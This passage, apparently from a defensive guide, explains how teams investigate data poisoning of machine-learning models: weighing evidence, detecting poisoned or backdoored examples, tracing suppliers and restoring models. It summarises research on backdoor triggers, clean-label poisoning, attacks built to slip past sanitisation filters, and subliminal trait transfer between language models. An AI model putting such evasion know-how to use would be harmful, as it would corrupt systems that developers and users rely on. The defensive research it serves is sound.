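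The team also found some real problems. Older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Repeatedly summarising long conversations also lowered performance, and users were doing this more often. They found no single large cause and concluded that a combination of smaller ones was responsible.

Some of OpenAI's best engineers may have missed an ordinary software fault during a week of full-time searching. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch says that a fault in the program released on 1 October went unnoticed until he reported it in January 2026. That fault can't explain the earliest complaints, which began around mid-September. Even so, a team that finds no innocent cause after an afternoon of looking has only weak evidence of poisoning.

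### Weighing the clues

Probability can help a team decide how much a clue should change its mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company notices 10,000 drops in performance over many years. Poisoning causes 1 per cent of them, or 100, and the other 9,900 have other causes. The drop is abrupt in 70 per cent of the poisoning cases and 30 per cent of the rest.

That makes 70 abrupt drops from poisoning and 2,970 from other causes. The chance that poisoning caused a particular abrupt drop is then

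70 / (70 + 2,970) = 2.3 per cent

An abrupt drop more than doubles the probability of poisoning, but an innocent cause is still far more likely. A gradual drop lowers the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

Suppose the company then finds that most of the model's new mistakes help one sender, and that a single supplier account changed the labels responsible. It estimates that this pattern appears in 40 per cent of abrupt drops caused by poisoning and 2 per cent of other abrupt drops, which makes it 20 times as likely when there is poisoning. Of the 70 poisonings, 28 fit the pattern, compared with about 59 of the 2,970 other drops. The probability of poisoning is now 28 / (28 + 59), or 32 per cent.

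It is easier to add further clues by working with odds, which divide the probability of poisoning by the probability of any other cause:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the clue if poisoned / probability of the clue if not)

Here the calculation is 1/99 × 70/30 × 20 = 0.47, which again corresponds to a probability of 32 per cent. The company can multiply the numbers only if it has allowed for any connection between the clues. For instance, a sudden drop and a sudden burst of complaints are largely the same evidence, so counting both in full would make poisoning look more likely than it is.

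The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Share of drops caused by poisoning | After an abrupt drop | After the second clue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 32% |
| 10% | 21% | 84% |

Depending on how often poisoning happens, the same evidence could justify anything from a routine check to stopping all work with the supplier. A company therefore needs some idea of that rate.

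### How common is poisoning?

Muncaster (2025), in *The state of information security report 2025*, reports that 26 per cent of companies said they had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. A research firm surveyed 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in Britain and 1,001 in the United States. The Infosecurity Magazine headline *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* presents their answers as established fact.

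With this many respondents, chance would normally shift the figure by less than two percentage points. The larger problem is that respondents may not have known whether their company had been attacked, because poisoning is hard to detect and easy to confuse with other faults. They also didn't have to provide proof. If only 1 per cent of companies had been attacked and all of them correctly answered "yes", mistaken "yes" answers from a quarter of the others would have brought the figure to 26 per cent. Victims who hadn't noticed an attack would have caused the opposite error by answering "no".

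Only 19 per cent of the companies surveyed reported ransomware, although ransomware attackers have to make themselves known to demand money. If poisoning were more common than ransomware, one would expect many more documented cases. The survey also found that 71 per cent of companies had been fined over data protection in the past year, which seems very high for a cross-section of firms. ISMS.online, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing security and compliance, so it benefits if customers worry about these risks. The answers may still be true, but they are weak evidence of how often poisoning occurs.

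Even an accurate survey of this kind wouldn't supply the starting estimate for the calculation, which is the share of drops that poisoning causes. It measures the share of companies that have suffered an attack. If 26 per cent of companies had one poisoning a year, and every company noticed 20 drops a year, poisoning would cause at most 0.26 / 20, or 1.3 per cent, of the drops.

Documented cases aren't a good basis for an estimate either. The false antivirus verdicts and Google's reports of spammers misusing the "not spam" button show that people do try to corrupt training data and shared labels. But Carlini and colleagues found no sign of malicious tampering in the large picture collections they checked, and companies blamed ordinary faults in all five postmortems described here. Those five aren't a random sample, because companies choose which failures to write about and may prefer to keep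 an attack secret. Even in a random sample of five, finding no poisoning would be consistent with a true share as high as 45 per cent.

A company can learn more from its own records. If it has traced 200 earlier drops to their causes and none was poisoning, the true share of drops caused by poisoning is probably below about 1.5 per cent. That estimate holds only if the company identified the causes correctly and its suppliers and enemies haven't changed much since.

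## How are poisoned examples found in the training set?

Once a team has traced a drop in performance to its training data, it should save an exact, read-only copy of that data before searching for the bad examples, because suppliers update their files and developers keep cleaning theirs. The copy should include the labels, the record of where each example came from and the programs that filtered the data.

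Developers need to search the data the model was actually trained on, which may differ from what the supplier delivered. As Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics*, an attacker could break into a server after the developer has checked the data but before training starts. A team that searched only the checked copy would miss any examples the attacker added then.

### Comparing with the last good version

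The team then compares this copy with the data used to train the last model that worked well. Suppose the spam-filter company trained last year's filter on 7,500 emails, and the supplier has since delivered an updated set of 8,000. A program computes a hash of each email's text, uses the hashes to match emails across the two sets, and compares their labels.

| Result of the comparison | Emails |
|---|---|
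| Same text, same label | 7,300 |
| Same text, new label | 180 |
| New email | 520 |
| Missing from the new set | 20 |

At 15 seconds each, one person could read the 180 relabelled emails and the 520 new ones in about three hours. A simple word count might be enough, since all 180 relabelled emails contain "invoice" and were changed from "spam" to "legitimate". The 20 missing emails also matter, because deleting good examples can harm a model.

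Comparing a new version of the data with the old one can't find poison that was already in the old one. It can also produce thousands of irrelevant differences if the supplier has changed something trivial, such as how it stores line breaks, so the company should put both sets into the same format first. A supplier's first delivery has no earlier version to compare it with, so the whole set is suspect.

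### Reading a random sample

If the suspect part is too large to read, the team can check a random sample. When a share p of the items is poisoned, the probability that n random items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get that below 5 per cent, and so have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one bad item, n has to be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3 / p when p is small.

| Poisoned items | Poison rate | Items to read | Time at 15 seconds each |
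|---|---|---|---|
| 180 in 8,000 | 2.25% | 132 | 33 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 299 | 75 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 12 hours |
| 250 in 100 million | 0.00025% | 1.2 million | 5,000 hours |

Random inspection is therefore a good way to check for a careless supplier, but it is useless against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. The table also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad item. If the inspector notices only half, the sample has to be about twice as large, and if every label looks right, as in clean-label poisoning, no sample is large enough.

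One wrong label is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary datasets contain many. A sample is much more informative if the team already knows where the model fails and can draw the sample from there. Of the 300 training emails that contain "invoice", 180 have the wrong label, so reading four of the 300 at random gives a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong label. Reading all 300 takes 75 minutes and finds all 180.

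### Labels that disagree with the model

The search for labels that a trained model finds unlikely, which exposed errors in well-known test sets, also works on training data. The model shouldn't have seen the label it is checking, because it may have memorised it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore split the data into four parts and trained four models, each on three of the parts, to make predictions for the remaining one. This is called cross-validation. Their method then works as follows:

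1. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the label. This average is the threshold for the class.
2. For each example, look for classes whose probability reaches their own threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
3. If that class differs from the example's label, treat the label as a suspected error.
4. Remove the suspects or send them to a person, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another class.

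Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent for "spam" and 95 per cent for "legitimate". An email labelled "legitimate" is suspect if the model gives it an 85 per cent probability of being spam. An email labelled "spam" is not suspect if the model gives it a 70 per cent probability of being legitimate. Although the model rates "legitimate" as the more likely label, it usually assigns much higher probabilities to legitimate emails.

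Northcutt and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, after changing 20 per cent of the labels. The program found 86 to 88 per cent of the wrong labels, and 67 to 70 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong. At the lower end of both ranges, it flagged about 8,600 wrong labels and 4,200 correct ones. Removing the flagged pictures before training raised accuracy from about 78 to 91 per cent. The process took less than three hours on one machine.

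False alarms become a bigger problem when few labels are wrong. With only 500 wrong labels, the program would find about 430 at the same rate, so even a tenth as many false alarms would mean that half the examples it flagged were correctly labelled. On the original ImageNet training set, people checked 500 flagged pictures and found a real problem with 58 per cent, including pictures that fitted several labels and overlapping categories. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors this method finds and the ones people recognise.

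The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. The researchers had changed the CIFAR-10 labels in this way, so the experiment suited the method. A poisoner breaks the assumption by choosing particular examples to mislabel. The supplier's worker relabelled three-quarters of the spam about invoices, and each of the four models would train on about 135 of his 180 false labels. A filter that relied mainly on the word "invoice" would rate the 60 remaining correct "spam" labels as more suspicious than the 180 false ones.

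#### Asking the neighbours

Another check compares each example with those most like it. The program turns every example into a list of numerical features, finds, say, the ten nearest examples, and flags the example if most of them have a different label. This can expose some clean-label poison. The altered dog picture in the attack by Shafahi and colleagues had almost the same features as a fish, so most of its neighbours would have the label "fish".

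The check works only if most of an example's neighbours are labelled correctly. If the worker had relabelled one fake invoice in ten, the check would have caught the false labels, because most of the neighbouring invoices would still have had the correct one. He relabelled three in four, so a typical fake invoice has the same false label as about three-quarters of its neighbours, and the check misses it.

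Shan and colleagues tried a neighbour check called Deep K-NN on two newer clean-label attacks, each on two sets of pictures. Between 36 and 58 per cent of the examples it flagged really were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged between 47 and 80 per cent of the poisoned examples (its recall). Shan and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which is too harsh, because randomly chosen pictures would rarely be poisoned. But a team that acted on these results would throw out a lot of good data and might blame innocent suppliers.

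### Outlier filters, and attacks built to pass them

Outlier filters discard examples that look unusual, and can be used without knowing the attacker's goal. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to get past five such filters.

| What the filter discards | How an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|
| Examples far from the average of their class | Keep each fake just inside the limit |
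| Examples far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | Keep each fake just inside the limit |
| Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Bunch the fakes together, so that the model learns to fit them |
| Examples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data | Add enough similar fakes to create a pattern |
| Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Put more than five fakes in the same place |

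The last three filters look for isolated examples, so an attacker can evade them by bunching the fakes together. In principle, this doesn't weaken the attack. For two common kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, the researchers proved that if any set of fakes can produce a given bad model, copies of just two fakes, one in each class, can produce it too. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because an attacker can make every copy slightly different.

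Bunching fakes together doesn't defeat filters based on class averages, since a few of them can't move an average very far. Against such a filter, the attacker calculates the filter's limits and looks for the most harmful examples within them.

The attacker added 3 per cent poisoned data, and the developer discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of each class. With any of the five filters, the error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews. The same approach was much less effective on pictures. One of the attacks raised the error rate from 1 to 8 per cent on pictures of dogs and fish and had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7.

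Koh and colleagues gave their attacker every advantage, including the clean training data, the test set and the training method. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters, so the filters are still worth running against attackers who haven't prepared for them. Reading the emails would also help, because a fake made only of word counts may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. At this poison rate, someone who read 102 random emails would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fake.

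### Looking for a backdoor in the model's features

Examples that carry a backdoor trigger may look ordinary but still share a pattern in the model's internal features. The spectral signatures method looks for this pattern one class at a time. A program collects the features of every example with a given label, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then scores each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction, and removes the examples with the highest scores.

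Suppose the features of the genuine examples in a class have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned ones lie a distance D away in one direction. If a share e of the class is poisoned, the variance in that direction is

1 + e(1 − e)D²

With e at 5 per cent and D at 10, this is 5.75, so the direction stands out. With e at 0.1 per cent it is only 1.10, and a harmless difference, such as the one between short and long emails, could easily produce a larger value. The method therefore needs a fairly large group of poisoned examples that the model treats very differently from the rest.

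Activation clustering uses the same kind of information. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a free library of security tools, describes a version that records the activations, or outputs, of the network's last hidden layer for each training example and divides them into two groups. In the guide's example, one group consists of handwritten fours with the trigger, a small dot in the corner.

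The grouping program always produces two groups, even from clean data, so somebody has to decide whether either is poisoned. The library compares the groups' sizes, how far apart they are and how tightly the examples in each are clustered. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a simpler rule that removes the smaller group when a class divides clearly into two. That rule could wrongly remove good data if, for example, the "legitimate" class contained a small group of emails in Spanish.

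Shan and colleagues measured how well spectral signatures worked after someone had noticed an attack. Precision was 93 to 96 per cent and recall 90 to 94 per cent against three backdoors whose triggers the attacker had added to pictures digitally. The attacker had poisoned a tenth of the training data, which makes detection much easier. Precision fell to 43 per cent when the trigger was a real pair of glasses in photographs of faces, and to 2 per cent against a backdoor in a malware detector. They cite earlier researchers who reported that activation clustering also failed against both.

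The team can also use a third tool, Neural Cleanse, to try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model and then search the data for it. The tool worked well on the three digital triggers but found nothing in the other two cases.

### Working back from one mistake

All these methods search for anything suspicious. If a user has reported a particular wrong answer, the team can instead try to find the training examples that caused it. The direct way is to retrain the model without each example in turn and see whether the mistake goes away, but with 8,000 emails that means 8,000 training runs.

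Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For any example, a program can calculate the gradient, which describes how the loss on that example would change if each of the model's values changed slightly. Let g be the gradient for a training example and f the gradient for the reported mistake, calculated as though the wrong answer were right. Removing the training example from a set of n would then change the loss on the wrong answer by about

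(1/n) × f · H⁻¹g

where H describes how the training loss curves around the model's current values. A large positive result means that the model would be less inclined to give the wrong answer without that example.

This works well for simple models, but neural networks have so many values that using H takes a great deal of computation, and the estimates can be poor. Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier and got less than 69 per cent precision and recall. On the larger ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

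They attribute the poor results partly to redundancy among the poisoned examples. If 500 pictures train a model to respond to the same trigger, removing any one of them will leave that response intact, so each picture seems almost harmless on its own.

### Poison forensics

Shan and colleagues therefore designed a method that tests groups of examples. The investigator needs the model, all its training data, the exact input that went wrong and the answer the model gave. It has five steps:

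1. For each training example, calculate how the model's final layer would have to change for the model to forget it, meaning that it would give every possible answer the same probability.
2. Divide the examples into two groups, so that those requiring similar changes are together.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give equal probabilities on that group and the usual answers on everything else. This is called unlearning, and it is much cheaper than training a new model.
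4. Give this copy the input that went wrong. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group is innocent and the investigator sets it aside. Do the same for the other group.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and continue until no further group turns out to be innocent.

Suppose the spam filter has let through one fake invoice, and we remove the influence of a few thousand newsletters from a copy of the filter. If the copy still delivers the invoice, the newsletters weren't responsible. If we instead remove the influence of the relabelled invoices and the copy starts to block the fake one, the relabelled invoices probably caused the mistake.

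In the experiments, one backdoored model had a loss of 0.09 on the wrong answer, a probability of about 91 per cent. After the model had forgotten an innocent group, the loss fell to 0.02, or 98 per cent, because poison made up a larger share of the remaining data. After it had forgotten the poisoned group, the loss was 6.91, or 0.1 per cent.

The researchers tested six attacks on classifiers of pictures and malware, tracing 1,000 mistakes for each combination of attack and dataset. These are some of the results:

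| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital trigger, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Digital trigger, faces | 2.6 million | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Glasses as trigger, faces | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Clean-label, ImageNet | 1.3 million | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Clean-label trigger, malware | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

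Clean-label poison took longer to separate because it lies closer to the genuine data. On CIFAR-10, separating the poison from one such attack took about 11 rounds of grouping, compared with about three for a backdoor with false labels.

Most of the poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have had little effect on the attack. In the test with the glasses, the researchers removed only the missed pictures and repeated the attack, and its success rate fell by 0.08 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned pictures lowered it by 1.02 per cent.

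#### Attempts to evade it

The attacker also had full knowledge of the tracing method. The table shows the results when the attacker tried to hide the poison in the large set of faces.

| What the attacker did | Success of the attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Made the poison more like clean data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Added 10,000 harmless pictures to blur the boundary | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
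| Split the poison into two distinct groups | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

Making the poison harder to trace usually made it less effective. Splitting it was the exception, since the attack stayed strong, but the investigator could still find nearly all of the poison. Combining two triggers in one input didn't help the attacker either. The method held up well against these countermeasures. The researchers write in their overview that none lowered precision or recall by as much as 4 per cent, but the 10,000 extra pictures lowered precision by 5.7 points.

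#### What it can't settle

Not every mistake comes from poisoned data. If forgetting either of the first two groups makes the model less confident in the wrong answer, neither group can be ruled out, so the method stops and assumes the mistake has another cause. The researchers tried this on 500 ordinary errors and 2,000 inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a clean model, and the method didn't attribute any of them to poisoning. They didn't test errors caused by honest mislabelling. The method would probably flag a batch of emails that a supplier had misunderstood just as it would flag one that somebody had sabotaged.

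An attacker might also create a mistake that makes the method blame an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues call this a false flag. They want a person to confirm the result, using reliable records of where the data came from, before anyone accuses a supplier.

The method can't start until somebody notices a wrong answer and keeps the input. It finds only the poisoned examples that caused that answer, so a model with two backdoors would need two investigations. The tests with triggers and false labels also used a 10 per cent poison rate by default, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would find a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large training set.

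In federated learning, participants keep their own data, so nobody can group all the examples in one place. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that looks for the malicious participants instead.

### When there is nothing suspicious to read

In a 2025 experiment on subliminal learning, one model's preference for owls spread to a nearly identical model through lists of numbers. The lists would pass any human inspection, because a filter had removed everything except numbers and the punctuation between them.

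The effect seems to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 lists for each animal. They link the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original values alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of the original values, the new table is

W + (α/r) × BA

where B and A are much smaller tables and α controls the size of the change. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. The liking passed on best at a middling rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and became weak or disappeared if the rank was much lower or higher. When the researchers trained all the model's values instead, it disappeared.

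The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. Before training, the model Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its replies to questions such as what its favourite animal is. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, that rose to 50.4 per cent with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. A developer who tested the model without that prompt would have seen little change.

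These results make subliminal learning an unreliable tool for an attacker, but they don't rule it out. The original team also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI doesn't publish details of how that service fine-tunes models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies.

Nief and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the effect vanished when researchers excluded from training the digits that the two models would have predicted differently. This suggests that those digits carry the signal. To use this as a check, a developer would need access to the model that generated the data. Without that access, the most useful precaution is to record which model generated each batch and to be more careful when that model is closely related to the one being trained.

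### Tracing what a language model says to its training text

When a chatbot repeats a false claim about vaccines, its developer would like to know which training documents caused it. Researchers call finding those documents training data attribution, and the main obstacle is the size of the gradients. For a model with 7 billion adjustable values, each gradient has 7 billion numbers and takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of 100 million documents would take 1.4 billion gigabytes.

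Researchers therefore compress the gradients or calculate them for only part of the model. At 4,096 numbers per document, the same collection would take up about 820 gigabytes. But they still have to run the model on all the text to produce the gradients, and compression loses information. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces unwanted behaviour in language models to training examples, cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. It also describes methods that depend on repeated retraining as infeasible even for moderately sized models.

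*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids using H. The investigator makes two copies of the model, then trains one slightly towards the reply in question and the other slightly away from it. The investigator then runs every training example through both copies, and the examples whose loss changes most are the most likely sources.

Running two copies of the model on every example is practical for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, but much less so for the full training text. Running a model on a piece of text takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it, so running two copies on the full text would take about two-thirds as much computation as the original training, just to explain one reply.

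*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes a method meant to reduce the computation needed for each question about a training example's influence. The method compares the answers of two versions of the model, one that gives the example slightly more weight and one that gives it slightly less. Each question then takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The method saves the most for a developer with many questions about the same data, because someone must first work out how each suspected example or group would shift the model.

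Attribution software is becoming easier to get. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a free library that collects attribution methods for large language models, and cites another, Bergson (2026). Accuracy is still a problem, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that it gets worse when the training data contains redundant documents or distractors. Poison is often redundant, since an attacker may plant 250 versions of the same lesson, and the model would learn it without any one of them. The paper proposes scoring each token in a document and combining only the highest scores, so that a long stretch of ordinary text doesn't hide a short relevant passage.

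Researchers judge these methods by checking whether they can predict how a model would answer after retraining on a random part of the data, or by planting known sources and checking whether the method ranks them first. The second test matters more to an investigator, but a high rank alone doesn't prove that a document caused the reply.

For now, it makes sense to narrow the search before calculating any gradients. If the failed requests share an odd phrase, an ordinary text search will find every document that contains it, using a tiny fraction of the computation. The developer can then use attribution to rank a few thousand candidates. To test the result on a fine-tuning set, the developer can train one model without the 100 highest-ranked examples and another without 100 random ones. If the false claim disappears only from the first model's output, the highest-ranked examples very probably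 caused it.

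## How is the source traced and the model restored?

The spam-filter company could correct its 180 wrong labels in about 45 minutes, but if it stopped there, whoever changed them could do the same to the next delivery. According to Shan and colleagues, an investigation can lead either to an unreliable data supplier, which the company can drop, or to a weak point such as a breached server, which it can secure. If the company drops an honest supplier when its own server was breached, it loses good data and the intruder can still get in.

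To get from bad examples to their source, the company needs records that it started keeping before it suspected anything.

### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash taken when the data arrives | Whether the stored copy has changed since | Whether the data was sound on arrival |
| Supplier's digital signature | Whether the data has changed since the supplier signed it | Whether it was sound before that, and whether someone had stolen the supplier's key |
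| Change log | Which account changed which label, and when | Who was using the account |
| Access log | Which accounts and machines could have altered the file | What their users intended |
| Annotator's number on each label | Whose work contains the errors | Whether the errors were deliberate |
| Web address and download time | Which site delivered the file | Who controlled the site that day |

A hash of the whole file can show only that something in it has changed, while a separate hash for each email and its label also shows which ones changed and takes almost no extra effort. The company should store the hashes where people who can edit the data can't replace them.

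To add a digital signature, the supplier calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The company checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a label since the supplier signed the file. But if the worker relabelled the 180 emails before then, the signature is valid even though the labels are wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), a guide to supply-chain risks, gives the same warning about hashes and signatures. It describes more thorough methods, which would show every change since a dataset was created, as still in development.

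The NSA and its partners want the original data signed, every later revision signed by the person who made it, and another signature when the customer takes the data in. They also recommend a ledger of changes that people can add to but not edit. One common way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Here eₖ is the new entry, such as "label of email 4,012 changed to legitimate by account 7", and H is the program that calculates hashes. If someone rewrites entry 40 of 500, every hash from the 40th onwards changes. An intruder with full control of the ledger could recalculate them all, so the company should give a copy of the latest hash to someone outside the team.

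NCSC also suggests recording simple totals, including the number of examples with each label. The worker's changes lowered the number of spam emails in the training set from 2,400 to 2,220. Someone could find the version where the number fell by checking the saved totals, without reading any emails.

### Following the labels back

Suppose the company and its supplier kept all these records. The investigation might go like this:

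1. The company compares its stored emails with the hashes from 10 March, when they arrived. They match, so nobody changed the labels in the company's own storage.
2. The supplier's signature is valid. The labels were therefore wrong before the file left the supplier, unless someone else had its key.
3. The supplier's change log shows that one account relabelled all 180 emails on the evening of 3 March, after a second annotator had approved the original labels.
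4. The access log shows where the user of that account logged in. A login from the worker's usual computer during a shift points to the worker, while one from an unfamiliar network suggests a stolen password.

If the hashes in step 1 had not matched, the company would have had to look at its own staff and servers instead.

For data from the web, the investigator checks whether the bad pictures share a domain. If most of them do, and that domain changed owners between the publication of the list and the download, split-view poisoning becomes a likely explanation. The company then needs the domain's registration history and its own download records.

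Without a change log, the company can only count suspicious examples by source. These counts can mislead when suppliers handle different kinds of data. A supplier might provide 10 per cent of all examples but 60 per cent of the suspicious ones because it handles all the invoices and most of the mistakes are about invoices. It would be fairer to have another supplier label some of the same invoices and compare the results.

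The company that sold the labels may not have made them. Shan and colleagues note that training data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers, each of which would need to keep its own records. If two of them poisoned the data together, an investigation that found only half of the poison might miss one of them completely.

Federated learning has no central file to search. Jia and colleagues prove that their tracing method can distinguish malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning. They also report that it worked on five standard datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it.

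### Searching by retraining

A company with poor records can still find a bad batch by retraining the model without some of the data. Suppose 16 suppliers each provided one batch, and exactly one batch is bad. Leaving out one batch at a time could take 16 training runs, while leaving out half of the remaining suspect batches each time takes four.

| Run | Batches left out | Score | Remaining suspects |
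|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Still low | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 9 to 12 | Recovers | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | Still low | 11 and 12 |
| 4 | 11 | Recovers | 11 |

Batches no longer suspected of being poisoned go back into the training set. With n suppliers, the search takes log₂ n runs, rounded up, so searching 1,000 suppliers would take only ten runs.

The company can also do the four runs at the same time. It numbers the suppliers from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary codes. The first run leaves out every supplier whose first digit is 1, the second run leaves out every supplier whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the score recovers only in the first and third runs, the bad data came from the supplier with code 1010, which is supplier 10.

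The score has to measure the fault the company is looking for. For a backdoor, that means checking whether the filter still delivers messages with the trigger, since overall accuracy may never have changed. Removing half of the data in the first run may itself lower the score, so the company can train a second model without the other half and compare the two models' scores.

#### When the search accuses the wrong supplier

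Suppose batches 3 and 11 are both bad, and either one alone keeps the score low. Run 1 leaves out batches 1 to 8, but batch 11 is still in the training set, so the score stays low and the company suspects batches 9 to 16. Run 2 leaves out batches 9 to 12, but batch 3 is back in the training set, so the score stays low and the company suspects batches 13 to 16. Runs 3 and 4 also give low scores, and the company wrongly blames supplier 16.

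A fifth run without batch 16 would expose the mistake, because the score wouldn't recover. The company could then add each of the 16 batches separately to data it trusts. This takes 16 runs, but the company can find any number of bad suppliers this way, as long as each batch does visible harm by itself. The relabelled invoices in an earlier example passed this kind of test in small batches and did damage only when combined.

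Random variation between training runs can also lead the search to the wrong supplier. Suppose a clean filter scores 97.8 per cent on average and a poisoned one 96.8, and scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the company sets the threshold halfway, at 97.3, each run has about a 5 per cent chance of landing on the wrong side. The chance that all four runs are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so nearly one search in five would identify the wrong supplier. Training four copies for each step and averaging their scores cuts the chance of a wrong result to about 1 in 600, but it takes 16 runs, as many as testing the suppliers one by one.

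A spam filter may train in minutes, so 16 training runs are practical. The developer of a large language model would again have to limit the search to the fine-tuning data, or use a smaller model and hope that the same batch harms both models.

Some companies could do part of the tracing in advance by training several models on different datasets or subsets and comparing them, as the Australian Signals Directorate suggests. If one dataset is bad, the models trained on it may give noticeably different answers from the rest.

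### Malice, intrusion or mistake

Knowing which supplier sent the bad labels doesn't settle who is to blame.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake | An instruction that leads to exactly these errors, and the same errors from everyone who followed it |
| Insider at the supplier | Changes from one person's account and usual computer, after colleagues had approved the correct labels |
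| Compromised supplier | Logins from unfamiliar networks, or a backup at the supplier that differs from what it delivered |
| Malicious supplier | Several accounts making the same changes with managers' approval, or correct labels in the copies sent to other customers |
| Insider or intruder at the developer | A stored copy that no longer matches the hash taken on arrival |

A malicious supplier can also alter its own logs, so the customer should give more weight to evidence the supplier can't edit, such as hashes the customer recorded when the data arrived and copies held by other customers. The customer should also ask for the original files and logs before revealing which labels look suspicious. Missing logs are weak evidence of guilt, because many honest companies keep bad records.

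The supplier can refuse to hand anything over unless the contract requires it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises customers to put security requirements, such as audit rights, into contracts early.

Even a very good detection tool can implicate an innocent company. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples their method flagged were poisoned. Out of 1,000 flagged examples, up to 16 could therefore be clean, and all 16 might come from one small supplier.

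The company can act before it knows the motive. In all five cases, it should stop using new data from the supplier until it understands what happened, and tell the supplier that this is a precaution.

### Stopping the damage

The company should first stop the model from getting worse. If the filter retrains itself on new mail, the company should turn that off. It should then save copies of the model, data and logs before anyone changes them. It should move the suspect batch to a separate store that no training program can read, rather than delete it, because the batch is evidence.

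The company then has to decide whether to withdraw the model or go back to an earlier one. The NCSC advises developers to keep versions of their datasets and models so that they can return to a known good state. The right version depends on when the bad data arrived, which may be long before anyone noticed. Suppose the company received the poisoned emails on 10 March, released a filter trained on them on 1 April, and got its first complaint on 20 April. A backup from 19 April would restore the poisoned filter. The company needs the filter it was using in March and a snapshot of the data from before 10 March.

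An older filter will miss newer kinds of spam. If fake invoices are the main worry, the company could add a fixed rule that sends every invoice from an unknown sender to a person until a new filter is ready. A developer with no trustworthy earlier version may have to withdraw the model.

Going back to the old filter doesn't undo what the poisoned one did, so the company should run the restored filter on all the mail that has arrived since 1 April and ask the accounts department whether it paid any fake invoices. For a cancer detector, this would mean finding every patient whose scan went through the faulty model. NCSC advises organisations to consider for how long they might need to be able to explain decisions based on a model, and whether they would need its logs, internal values or training data to do so.

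#### Other models built on the same data

The company may have used the 8,000 emails for more than one model. The NCSC points out that several models can be trained on the same dataset, and that a model can learn from more than one. The NSA and its partners also tell customers to track the data behind a model's versions and descendants.

This search is easier with a machine-learning bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into a system. If every model has one, the company can find every model whose list includes the hash of the bad batch. The company should also look for models trained on the filter's output. If the poisoned filter labelled last month's mail, and those labels were used to train a second filter, the second filter is affected too, even though it was never trained on the supplier's emails.

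### Rebuilding the model

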